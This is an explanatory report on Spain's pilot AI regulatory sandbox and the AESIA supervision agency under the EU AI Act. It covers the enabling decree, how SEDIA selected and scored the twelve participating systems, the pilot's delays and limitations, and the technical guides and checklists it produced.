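# Spain's AI regulatory sandbox and its AI supervision agency, AESIA

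## The AI Act's requirements and why Spain tested them early

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which firms develop or test a product under a regulator's guidance. In Spain's pilot AI sandbox, companies tried out the European Union's rules for high-risk artificial intelligence on their own products before those rules became binding. The Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), part of the Spanish government, ran the pilot with the backing of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The two announced it in June 2022. Twelve AI systems entered in April 2025 and eleven finished. The closing event took place on 12 June 2026, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. Over the same years, Spain founded the Spanish Agency for the Supervision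 of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in A Coruña.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some practices outright and places its main product requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The law professor Deirdre Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, describes it as a marriage of product-safety law and fundamental rights. As with toys or medical devices, the maker has to show that the product meets the requirements, and no public authority licenses every product before sale. For AI, those requirements also cover harms such as discrimination. Compliance therefore depends largely on whether a company can work out what the law requires of it.

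### Which systems are high-risk, and who is responsible

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is under existing product law, if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I of the AI Act, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second depends on the system's use, and Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software that filters job applicants, for example, is high-risk because of its purpose, whatever technique it uses.

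A system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. The company decides for itself whether its system is exempt, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. The European Commission had to publish guidelines with worked examples by 2 February 2026. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft when the Spanish pilot closed, and were open for comment until 23 July 2026.

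The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, and places most of the obligations on providers. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, which the Spanish decree calls the "user", uses the system under its own authority. For example, a software firm that sells a credit-scoring tool is a provider, and a bank that uses the tool to assess loan applicants is a deployer.

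### What a provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 contain seven requirements for a high-risk system:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.
- Data governance (Article 10): the data for training, validation and testing must meet quality criteria, including checks for bias.
- Technical documentation (Article 11): a written file, ready before sale, lets authorities judge whether the system complies.
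- Record-keeping (Article 12): the system logs events automatically while it runs.
- Transparency (Article 13): instructions tell the deployer what the system can do, where it is weak and how to read its output.
- Human oversight (Article 14): people must be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system must perform at an appropriate level and withstand errors and attacks.

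The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written internal procedures for meeting these requirements. It must also have a plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence on how the system behaves once in use.

These requirements are goals rather than measurements. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill the gap. A provider who follows them gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standards cover. The standards are voluntary, but a provider who doesn't follow them has to work out its own proof of compliance. Ahern cites two other scholars' view that standardisation is "where the real rule-making"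 will happen. She also reports serious doubt about whether a technical standard can capture something as open-ended as a fundamental right.

The standards are late. In 2025 Ahern expected the drafting to continue into 2026, which left sandbox operators little or no time to absorb the finished standards. In July 2026 EU legislators were still citing the delay as a reason to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

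The lack of harmonised standards matters most at the conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale or use, that a high-risk system meets the AI Act. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out this check internally. A provider of a biometric system may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. A firm selling recruitment software therefore assesses its own product, for now without agreed standards to check it against. Practical guides based on real systems would help such a firm considerably,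 and the Spanish pilot set out to produce them.

### What a regulatory sandbox offers

Regulatory sandboxes are older than the AI Act. Sir Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, took the idea from clinical trials of medicines, and the United Kingdom's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016. According to the law firm Garrigues, Spain also had a sandbox for finance under a 2020 law and another for electricity under a 2022 decree. Financial sandboxes mostly help firms whose products fit badly into existing rules, and some regulators relax those rules during the test. Sandboxes under the AI Act have a different purpose, because a law written for AI already exists and the difficulty is in applying it.

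Article 57 governs these sandboxes, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces it as amended in 2026. The provider and the authority first agree on a plan. For a limited time, the provider then develops, trains, tests or validates its system under supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions, while the authority explains what it expects and how to meet the requirements. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons and, on request, supplies written proof of what the provider completed successfully. The provider can use both documents in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products in use and can order corrections or impose penalties, must take the documents "positively into account", with the stated aim of speeding up the assessment "to a reasonable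 extent".

Participants are also protected from fines for infringing the AI Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

Ahern stresses that a sandbox cannot grant a presumption of conformity, so a firm leaves with a report rather than a certificate. Other laws still apply, with a narrow exception for processing personal data in certain public-interest projects. The provider remains liable if a test harms someone. The authority also keeps its corrective powers and can permanently stop a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can mitigate.

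The merits of this arrangement are disputed. Novelli and colleagues, whom Ahern quotes, want assessments that are "genuinely simplified and accelerated" for firms that come out of a sandbox, so that they don't have to do the same work twice. Others worry that approval after a short supervised test would give the public false confidence. Ahern suspects that large firms with good lawyers will skip the sandbox because they would have to show officials their trade secrets and possible shortcomings. The main users would then probably be smaller companies, and the AI Act gives priority access to small and medium-sized firms and start-ups from the EU. Spain's pilot, however, ran under a national decree of November 2023, which predates the final text of Article 57.

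### The deadlines now in force

Every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. It may set one up jointly with other states, or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it by a year and also postponed the dates for high-risk systems.

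| Duty | Deadline in the 2024 text | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I product laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| One sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun to apply. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. If a system is already on the market when the new dates arrive, the AI Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

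Few governments were ready for the earlier sandbox deadline. Ahern surveyed public information up to June 2025 and found only Spain's sandbox operating. Marcelin (2026) draws on Ahern's survey in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, and counts 16 member states that had not communicated any plans. The Commission had not helped much, as its detailed rules for running a sandbox were still only a draft from December 2025 when Marcelin was writing in April 2026.

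### The Brussels launch and the slow start

Spain launched the pilot with the Commission in Brussels on 27 June 2022, long before any of this was compulsory. The AI Act was then a fourteen-month-old proposal. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, and Nadia Calviño, then first vice-president of the Spanish government, opened the event remotely, according to CEN and CENELEC (2022), two of the European standards bodies, which sent a director to speak there.

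According to the European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022), Spain's pilot would bring authorities and AI developers together to define best practices, so that the AI Act could be implemented within two years. It would also produce easy-to-follow guidelines, particularly for small companies. Other member states could observe or join, and the Commission thought the scheme might grow into a pan-European sandbox. The two-year target has since slipped, and the rules for Annex III systems now apply three years and four months after the Act's entry into force.

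Spain's plan for the pilot included the parts of the law that apply after the design work. The Spanish trade publication ESMARTCITY described a study of how conformity assessments and post-market activities would operate, with control methods that national supervisors could use later. Spain also had a political motive, because it was due to hold the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, in the second half of 2023. Arellano Toledo, in *El sandbox regulatorio en España para la implementación del Reglamento Europeo*, writes that Spain hoped to use the presidency to push the AI Act towards approval, drawing on its experience with the sandbox. Ahern adds a commercial reason for any country to move early, which is to attract AI businesses and give domestic firms a head start on compliance.

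Tests were to begin in October 2022, with results due in the second half of 2023, during Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU. The budget of about €4.3 million over roughly three years came from the EU recovery funds allotted to Spain.

The pilot missed all of those dates. Before the presidency began, Arellano Toledo still expected measurable results within months and thought that companies might already be taking part, although no call for participants had opened. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation, dates the pilot's draft decree to 29 May 2023, seven months after testing should have started. Garrigues' *Spain artificial intelligence regulatory sandbox has arrived* presents that draft as preparation for a coming requirement, since amendments to the proposed AI Act in June 2023 made sandboxes mandatory instead of recommended.

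On 3 October 2023 the ministry opened a pre-registration for companies and experts to declare an interest, which gave them no advantage in the later selection. The Council of Ministers approved the decree on 7 November, less than two months before the presidency ended. SEDIA issued the first call for applications more than a year later, on 20 December 2024, with a deadline of 30 January 2025. Testing began on 3 April 2025, thirty months later than announced.

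The reasons for the delay are largely undocumented. Digital Policy Alert's timeline gives none, and neither does ESMARTCITY's report on the pre-registration, which notes only that the AI Act was then expected to pass before the end of 2023. The unfinished law cannot fully explain the delay, because the 2022 schedule already had companies testing against a proposal. The delay changed what the pilot could achieve. Results in 2023 might have informed the negotiations over the AI Act, whereas the companies that began in April 2025 were preparing for an adopted law whose main duties were then due to apply in sixteen months.

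## The decree and the test procedure

*Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) sets the pilot's rules. Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), published it on 9 November 2023. A royal decree is a government regulation and ranks below an act of parliament. This one relies on Article 16 of Spain's 2022 start-up law, which allows the government to create sandboxes by regulation. SEDIA runs the whole procedure, from issuing calls for applications and choosing participants to advising them and reviewing their work.

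### Who could take part

Under Article 5, companies and public bodies can take part as providers if they are resident in Spain or have a permanent establishment there. A foreign company can also join as part of a group whose representative is based in Spain. A deployer may take part only alongside the provider of the system it uses, and if SEDIA removes the provider, the deployer must leave too. A provider may propose more than one system, but SEDIA admits only one. The system must be mature enough to go on the market or into service by the end of the pilot.

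Article 5 excludes systems for military, defence or national security purposes from the sandbox. It also excludes systems that manipulate people subliminally, exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, or score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It excludes real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places, except where strictly necessary for purposes such as finding a missing child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

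### From the implementation plan to the exit report

The requirements in Article 11 correspond to those in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, with small additions. The transparency requirement, for instance, also covers avoiding discriminatory bias. At the start, each participant and SEDIA agree on an implementation plan, which sets out the requirements the participant will address.

While the participant adapts its system, SEDIA can supply technical guides and individual advice. All participants meet about once a month, sometimes with ministries or the European Commission. A group of unpaid independent experts, who may not enter the pilot themselves, helps the participants and suggests improvements to the guides. Participants may use existing technical standards as evidence of compliance. After making the changes, the provider must also report how they affected the gender gap.

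The self-assessment of compliance follows under Article 13. The provider, together with the deployer if there is one, checks four things:

- the system meets the requirements in the implementation plan;
- the quality management system follows SEDIA's specifications;
- the development process and the monitoring arrangements match the technical documentation;
- the technical documentation is complete.

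The provider then submits the documents to SEDIA. If SEDIA is satisfied, it invites the provider to present and defend the self-assessment in person. If not, the provider has three months to correct the failings, and SEDIA ends the provider's participation if any remain.

This review consists mostly of reading documents. SEDIA may order specific tests to verify the conclusions, but Article 13 does not require it to. A pass shows that a provider could document and defend its compliance, which is weaker evidence than an independent test of the system.

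Under Article 14, the provider also sets up post-market monitoring in proportion to the system's risks and intended use. During the pilot, it collects data from deployers or other sources to check that the system still meets the requirements. If the product is already on sale, the provider may limit monitoring to one or a few deployers. Each participant writes a final report before leaving, and those who complete every phase receive a certificate of participation and SEDIA's evaluation of their results.

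### Liability, confidentiality and leaving early

Article 17 makes participants liable for harm their system causes during the pilot if the harm results from non-compliance, fault, negligence or intent. Article 18 protects business plans, trade secrets and self-assessment data. SEDIA may use fully anonymised information to write its guides, but it needs a participant's consent to present that participant's practice as an example.

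Article 24 lets a participant ask to withdraw for justified reasons. SEDIA has fifteen working days to decide, and the participant may leave if SEDIA does not answer in that time. Article 25 allows SEDIA to end a participant's test early, after a hearing. The grounds include a serious incident, a risk not identified in the application, failure to supply information, and failure to commit the resources the plan needs. Nobody receives compensation in either case, and SEDIA may offer the free place to the next applicant.

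SEDIA must publish a report of conclusions on its website, with good practices and recommendations, but the decree sets no deadline. SEDIA "may" offer the technical guides, and it decides when to make them public.

### What changed between the decree and the call

When the government approved the decree, the Commission, the Council and the Parliament each had their own version of the AI Act. Spain chose the Council's position of late 2022 as its reference text. Annex II of the decree reproduces the Council's list of high-risk uses, and Annex I commits SEDIA to updating the participants' technical documents if the negotiations changed anything important.

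SEDIA's call of December 2024 used the final AI Act instead of the draft. SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), a set of slides for applicants, shows that this changed who could apply. The decree's biometric category covers only remote identification, but the call also accepted emotion recognition. The call added software that monitors exams for cheating. It was narrower for AI in regulated products, accepting systems under three EU laws, on machinery, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, while the decree lists twelve.

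The call also dropped general-purpose AI systems and foundation models, which the decree had admitted, and accepted only high-risk systems. General-purpose systems perform broad functions such as translation or image recognition. Developers train foundation models on very large amounts of unlabelled data and can adapt them to many tasks. According to the preamble in the BOE, the decree included general-purpose systems because other products can incorporate them and they can easily become high-risk.

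Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, pointed out in its opinion on the draft decree, *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023), that most of the proposed duties applied only to high-risk systems, so the pilot would mainly interest their providers. The requirements in Article 11 of the decree come from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so SEDIA would have had to test a foundation model against rules for a different kind of product.

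### How SEDIA scored the applications

The call offered twelve places. A provider had to own the intellectual property in its system, and the system had to be on the market or at least at technology readiness level 6, which means a prototype that works in a realistic environment. Each application also had to include between one and five start-ups or small or medium-sized companies. SEDIA scored the applications out of 100:

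| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum to pass |
|---|---|---|
| A. Innovation or technological complexity | 20 | 10 |
| B. Social, business or public-interest impact | 30 | 15 |
| C. Explainability and transparency of the algorithm | 5 | none |
| D. Alignment with Spain's Charter of Digital Rights | 5 | none |
| E. Maturity of the system | 5 | none |
| F. Quality of the technical report | 10 | none |
| G. Type of organisations involved, such as small companies, start-ups and deployers | 25 | none |
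| Total | 100 | 50 |

Suppose a company applies with a tool that ranks job candidates. The tool would help thousands of small employers, and the company brings two start-ups and a deployer with it. The application scores 26 on B, 4 on C, 5 on D, 4 on E, 8 on F and 20 on G, but only 8 on A because the technique is ordinary. It fails despite a total of 75, because the minimum on A is 10. A rival application with 10 on A, 15 on B and 25 across the other criteria passes with a total of 50. It might still not get a place, since SEDIA gave priority to variety across nine areas of use.

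The 25 points for the type of organisation fit the pilot's aim of helping smaller companies. The threshold for innovation is harder to justify, because many of the companies that will need help with the AI Act sell ordinary recruitment or credit-scoring tools, which are high-risk even when they use old techniques.

### The five phases

SEDIA planned to complete the pilot in twelve to thirteen months, in five phases:

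1. **Training.** Participants study each technical guide through videos or classes, and the experts give masterclasses.
2. **Analysis.** A diagnosis shows where each system falls short of the AI Act. The provider then commits to an adaptation plan with measures, weekly targets, staff and a timetable.
3. **Implementation.** The provider changes the system in short development cycles, and deployers and partners help to test it.
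4. **Self-assessment.** The provider checks the system against each guide, declares that it complies and submits its documents to SEDIA and AESIA. It also goes through a simulated conformity assessment with AESIA or other bodies.
5. **Post-market monitoring.** The provider writes a monitoring plan, SEDIA examines it for possible risks, and the provider puts it into practice.

The fourth phase goes beyond the decree, which leaves the review to SEDIA, by adding a simulated conformity assessment. This gave both the companies and the future supervisor some practice. The schedule was tight, however, since a provider that needed the full three months to correct its failings would use about a quarter of the planned time.

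### What participants gained

The pilot did not waive any laws or pay participants, and its result had no legal effect outside the pilot, so a company could reasonably question the benefit of joining.

The CNMC called the scheme a "sui generis" sandbox because participants volunteered to follow requirements that were not yet in force. The scheme's failure to waive the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems is a weak ground for criticism, because those duties did not yet bind anyone.

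The criticism is stronger for other laws. Data protection law applied in full, and a new medical device still had to pass the conformity assessment for medical devices. Article 15 of the decree also required participants to report serious incidents that might break existing law. If a sector-specific law covered the system, SEDIA was to pass the report to the responsible authority, which could take whatever measures it thought fit. The decree has no equivalent of the protection from fines in Article 57 of the AI Act, so participants had to report these incidents without any promise of leniency.

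The lack of payment matters less, because access was free and participants received training, consultancy and expert advice in return for their staff's time. CNMC cited a Commission estimate that bringing an average AI system into compliance costs €6,000 to €7,000, with a much wider range in particular cases. Providers of high-risk systems will have to pay this eventually. CNMC worried that participants would gain too much, because they would have a certificate and more mature products than their competitors when the law took effect. According to the administrative lawyer Ponce Solé (2026), in *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España*, SEDIA received 44 applications for the twelve places. This demand supports CNMC's view.

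The most serious limitation is that the self-assessment has no legal effect. The decree allows a provider to use it as a reference for the later conformity assessment, but does not treat the two as equivalent. Under Article 57, by contrast, authorities and notified bodies must take a sandbox's exit report into account. Ponce Solé concludes that the Spanish pilot does not meet the requirements of Article 57, although it works in much the same way as the sandboxes described there.

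How much this affects a company depends on its product. The provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own product, so it can reuse the documents it wrote in the pilot. A medical device company has to convince a notified body that has no duty to consider the pilot's results. For such a company, the decree provides only that the notified body may observe the self-assessment.

### The comments on the draft

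The government consulted several bodies before it approved the decree. The preamble in BOE lists a report from the AEPD, the data protection agency, but does not summarise it. The AEPD may have influenced the annexes, which increased from five in the draft that CNMC reviewed in July 2023 to seven in the final decree. Both new annexes concern data protection, which is the AEPD's remit, but the decree does not attribute them to the agency. One annex is a declaration in which applicants confirm that they comply with data protection law, and the other lists documents that SEDIA can demand, such as a risk analysis or an impact assessment.

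The consumer federation CECU (2023) commented on an earlier version in May 2023. The table compares the main requests from CECU and CNMC with the final text.

| Request | Final decree |
|---|---|
| CNMC: define foundation models | Article 3 contains a definition |
| CNMC: reconsider the exclusion of systems built only for scientific research | The exclusion is gone |
| CNMC: remove the preference for public-sector applicants | The preference is gone |
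| CNMC: allow projects to continue after the AI Act enters into force | The decree lasts until the AI Act applies, within a 36-month limit |
| CNMC: reconsider the residence rule and the limit of one system per provider | Both remain |
| CNMC: make the selection criteria more concrete | The criteria remain general, and each call sets their weights |
| CECU: add insurance to the high-risk list | Life and health insurance are on the list, with an exception for small companies' own systems |
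| CECU: require an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights | No such requirement |
| CECU: reverse the burden of proof or make liability independent of fault | Liability still depends on non-compliance or fault |
| CECU: clarify when SEDIA must publish the guides | No deadline |

The decree gives no reasons for these changes, so the comments may not have caused them. The final text reflects several of CNMC's technical points but not CECU's main requests on people's rights. CECU had argued that people would struggle to prove fault because AI systems are complex and opaque. It had also asked for the experts to include representatives of consumers and vulnerable groups. The final decree calls for at least one expert who combines AI with another field, such as ethics, law or data protection, but it does not reserve a place for people the systems affect.

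CECU's broadest objection was to using the Council's draft of the AI Act as the reference text. That draft classed police systems for predicting offences or detecting emotions as high-risk, while committees of the European Parliament wanted to ban them. Spain might therefore have tested systems that the EU was about to prohibit. The decree kept these systems on its list, and the problem remained until the December 2024 call used the final AI Act as the reference text.

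### Legal soundness and the end of the decree

Ponce Solé examines Spain's sandboxes against general principles of public law, and the pilot meets them fairly well. Vague selection criteria give officials a lot of discretion, but he considers this inherent in schemes that encourage innovation. He cites a 1992 ruling in which Spain's Constitutional Court held that experiments need too much flexibility to be regulated in detail beforehand. From a 2008 opinion by an advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, he takes the standard that unequal treatment is acceptable if an experiment is temporary and uses objective criteria to decide whom it covers. The pilot had a time limit, and the call set out weights and thresholds, although officials still had to judge how innovative a product was.

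Competition is the more difficult issue. Ponce Solé warns that sandboxes can give participants exclusive advantages. According to the preamble, the pilot creates no competitive advantage because its lessons will become public. CNMC accepted this reasoning only if the authorities released the knowledge in detail and in good time, and if they alone wrote the guides, so that participants could not slant them in their own favour. The legal case for giving twelve providers free help therefore depends heavily on publication, and the decree left its timing to SEDIA.

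The decree was to last 36 months at most, or until the AI Act became applicable in Spain. Ponce Solé finds this clause somewhat confusing, and the AI Act's staggered dates make it more so. If the clause refers to the Act's general date of application, the decree lapsed on 2 August 2026. If it refers to the duties for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027, the 36-month limit came first and the decree lapsed on 10 November 2026. Either way, the pilot had already closed. The draft would have ended the decree when the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than four months before SEDIA issued its first call.

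## The twelve systems and the guides they produced

SEDIA received 44 applications for the pilot's twelve places. It excluded three in a formal decision, the *Resolución* (March 2025), because two companies had each applied twice with the same system and the National Institute of Public Administration was not the provider of an AI system. SEDIA assessed the other 41 and announced twelve provisional choices on 3 April 2025. It rejected objections from two unsuccessful applicants and confirmed all twelve choices on 24 April. The descriptions below come from the Ministry for Digital Transformation's press release on the selection, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

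| High-risk area | Provider | System |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Credit scoring from people's bank transactions |
| Essential services | Galicia's ICT research centre (a foundation) | Processing of transcribed emergency communications at Galicia's 112 centre |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Age checks at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | BioSurveillance, facial recognition for crowds |
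| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs |
| Employment | Shakers | Matching of freelancers to business projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Real-time monitoring of transport infrastructure |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix Red | Cybersecurity for the remote management of electricity distribution |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Assistant that answers questions about operating instructions |
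| Medical devices | Bit&Brain Technologies | Help with sleep problems, using data from wearable sensors |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Patient monitoring through automated phone calls |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Assessment of the risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes |

### Who was turned down, and which uses are missing

SEDIA accepted up to two systems in each area and added Made of Genes to widen the range. The limit made places much harder to win in some areas than in others. According to SEDIA's final *Resolución* (April 2025), the Galician health service scored 67.5 with a generative AI tool for searching patient records but did not get a place, because two other medical systems scored higher. Shakers got a place with 54.0 because only one employment system scored higher.

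Of the 29 rejected applications, eleven fell short of a minimum score, eight passed but ranked too low in their area, and one was for a second system from Herta. The remaining nine, more than a fifth of all the applications SEDIA assessed, failed because the applicant had not shown that its system was high-risk, even though all nine had volunteered for a scheme about high-risk AI. The minimum score for innovation did not affect which systems were selected, because the only two applicants that failed on that ground alone had lower totals than the two winners in their area.

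No participants came from education, law enforcement, migration or justice. SEDIA received two applications in education, two in migration and one under "law, justice and democratic processes", but rejected all five for low scores or because the applicant had not shown that the system was high-risk. The pilot therefore gave SEDIA no direct experience of these four areas. This is a serious gap because schools, police forces, asylum offices and courts can use AI to make decisions that people find hard to escape or contest.

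### Facial recognition, Gemini and a vending machine

Herta designed BioSurveillance to identify many people at once in crowded, fast-changing places. The AI Act bans most real-time use of such software by police in public places, such as watching a public square. The ban depends on who uses the software and why, so it would not cover a stadium operator that scanned a crowd for banned fans. The operator would still be using a high-risk system and would also need a legal basis under data protection law. The ministry has not published the purpose that Herta declared, so outsiders cannot tell how close the test came to the prohibited use, or how SEDIA distinguished permitted uses from prohibited ones.

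In the Airbus system, a worker selects a document of standard operating instructions, and Google's Gemini model answers questions about it. Airbus is the provider and must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but Google trained the model and controls its updates. Airbus cannot inspect the training data for bias as it could with its own model, and a new version of Gemini might answer the same question differently. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. Neither SEDIA nor Airbus has published an answer on whether that documentation is enough for a high-risk system, which matters to every company in Airbus's position.

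It is also unclear why the Airbus assistant is high-risk. AI in machinery is high-risk only if it is a product or safety component that needs an outside assessment, and the ministry describes no safety function for the assistant.

Veridas submitted its vending-machine age check because only high-risk systems were eligible, according to its marketing page *AI Sandbox in Spain*. The company considers all its identification and authentication products low or minimal risk. Together with the nine rejections, these cases suggest that many companies will struggle even to establish whether the high-risk rules apply to them.

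### What happened during the pilot

The participants began with training and public consultancy in April 2025. SEDIA appointed 40 expert advisers about two months later, and its *Resolución* (June 2025) lists their names but not their employers or fields. AESIA, the AEPD, the Bank of Spain and the State Aviation Safety Agency also took part, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025). The Bank of Spain was an obvious choice for Dedomena's credit scoring and the aviation agency for Airbus, but the ministry does not explain what any of the four authorities did.

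Official accounts differ on how practical the exercise was. AESIA's checklist manual (2025) describes a "theoretical" test environment centred on training and advice, with a simulated conformity assessment. The ministry issued two Spanish versions of its closing press release, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One describes the last phase as verification of compliance with the AI Act, and the other describes it as support for compliance. The second wording fits the manual better. No results of technical tests on the twelve systems are public, and SEDIA has not disclosed whether it ordered any such tests.

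Eleven of the twelve systems finished, and their providers received diplomas on 12 June 2026. The ministry has not named the twelfth or said why it left. The provider may have asked to leave, or SEDIA may have removed it. Other providers would learn different things from a company that gave up over the cost of compliance and one that dropped a product.

Two versions of the closing press release also misdescribe the applicants. One Spanish version attributes the 44 applications to 18 small and medium-sized companies, six start-ups and a French firm, and the English version from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation repeats the first two figures. The other Spanish version omits the mistaken figures. SEDIA's lists show that 41 organisations submitted the 44 applications. The mistaken figures originally described the first meeting in April 2025, which the ministry expected up to 18 small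 and medium-sized companies and six start-ups to attend, including one French organisation. They probably included the partner companies that each applicant had to bring.

Participants have published few accounts of the work. Veridas lists benefits such as official recognition, expert support and a role in shaping standards, but gives no costs, staff hours or difficulties. None of the other providers appears to have published such figures. The pilot's budget averages roughly €360,000 per selected system, but that money also paid for the guides, and the average does not show what a company had to spend.

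SEDIA probably knows more about the difficulties than it has published, because the checklists asked participants to rate the difficulty of applying each measure as high, medium or low. Publishing an anonymous count of those ratings would show other companies which parts of the AI Act are hardest to apply.

### What the guides contain

The ministry announced the guides on 11 December 2025, and AESIA published them on its website. Two are introductory and thirteen are technical. A sixteenth document explains how to use the checklists, which are Excel files.

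Nine of the technical guides cover the seven requirements for high-risk systems, with a separate guide each for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other four cover conformity assessment, quality management, post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting.

The first introductory guide gives an overview of obligations, deadlines and roles, according to a summary by the government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026). The second, AESIA's guide 02 (2025), explains legal terms through five invented high-risk systems, which reappear in the technical guides:

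- cameras that recognise employees and record their working hours;
- a tool that assesses employees for promotion;
- a system that predicts social exclusion and decides who receives public aid, and how much;
- an insulin pump that adjusts the dose automatically;
- a police tool that estimates whether a complaint is false.

The examples help most where a small change in how a system is used alters its legal position. AESIA classes the cameras as high-risk when they identify staff and record their hours without any action by the employee, but a one-to-one identity check that only lets an employee into the building is not high-risk. The guides also cover law enforcement through the police tool, though no real police system took part in the pilot. The English translation is rough. For example, its tables translate *apartado*, the Spanish word for a section of a law, as "Aloof".

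It is hard to tell how much of this came from the pilot. SEDIA had drafted versions of the technical guides before the participants started, and the participants' experience was supposed to improve them. In August 2026 the ministry described the guides as a synthesis of the participating companies' good practices. But in the checklist manual, AESIA attributes the recommended measures to good practice in the software industry, which national and European bodies then validated. Because the recurring examples are invented, readers cannot easily tell what worked for one of the twelve providers from what SEDIA had already drafted.

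### A promotion tool and its risks, step by step

AESIA's risk-management guide (2025) covers Article 9 of the AI Act and uses the promotion tool as its running example.

1. **Decide how much risk is acceptable.** The provider scores probability from 1 to 3 and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies them, so the highest possible risk is 15. Promotion affects workers' fundamental rights, so the provider in the example sets a low limit of 4.
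2. **Describe the context.** The provider lists what could affect the analysis, above all people's rights. Here these are the right to non-discrimination and the right to data protection.
3. **Identify the risks.** The provider looks at each component of the system and asks what could go wrong. If the training data over-represents one group, the tool may discriminate. If the person in charge of the data leaks it, employees' personal details become public.
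4. **Score each risk.** The training database has no access controls, so a leak gets the highest probability, 3. Its impact on employees is serious, at 4. The risk is 3 × 4 = 12, three times the limit.
5. **Respond.** The provider can reduce the risk, accept it, avoid it by abandoning the activity, or transfer it, for example through insurance. Here it limits access to the data according to each person's role, and the score falls to 4.
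6. **Record and review.** The provider schedules the measures, documents the risk that remains and sets dates for reviewing the whole analysis.

AESIA does not show how the score falls from 12 to 4. If the impact of a leak stays at 4, the probability must have dropped from 3 to 1, which is a lot to expect from one control. AESIA also describes the result as below the limit, but it is equal to the limit.

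The choice of risk is more of a problem, because the guide's running example works through a solution to the data leak, while discrimination is the more distinctive danger of a promotion tool. AESIA scores unfair promotion at 3 × 3 = 9, also above the limit, but the example's solution would not reduce that risk. A separate Excel file contains fuller examples for two of the invented systems.

The method gives a small company a clear way to begin and makes it write down its assumptions. But it cannot establish that a system is safe enough, because the scoring is, by AESIA's own description, qualitative and subjective, and the provider sets its own limit. With a limit of 12, the same provider could have accepted the leak and done nothing. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no figure, and the guide leaves that judgement, the hardest one, to the provider.

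### How the checklists work

The checklists turn the guides' measures into a work plan. There are twelve according to the manual, but thirteen according to datos.gob.es. Each file has nine sheets, five with information and four for the company to fill in. Most of the manual's illustrations come from the transparency checklist.

For each measure, the company records the expected difficulty and chooses one of eight levels of progress. The spreadsheet then fills in the next task. If the provider of the promotion tool already gives employers clear instructions on how to read its scores but has never documented how it prepares those instructions, it selects level 6, "not documented and implemented", and the spreadsheet returns "document". If it had done neither, the spreadsheet would return "document and implement". Level 8 means the company considers the measure unnecessary for its system, and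 the spreadsheet removes the task.

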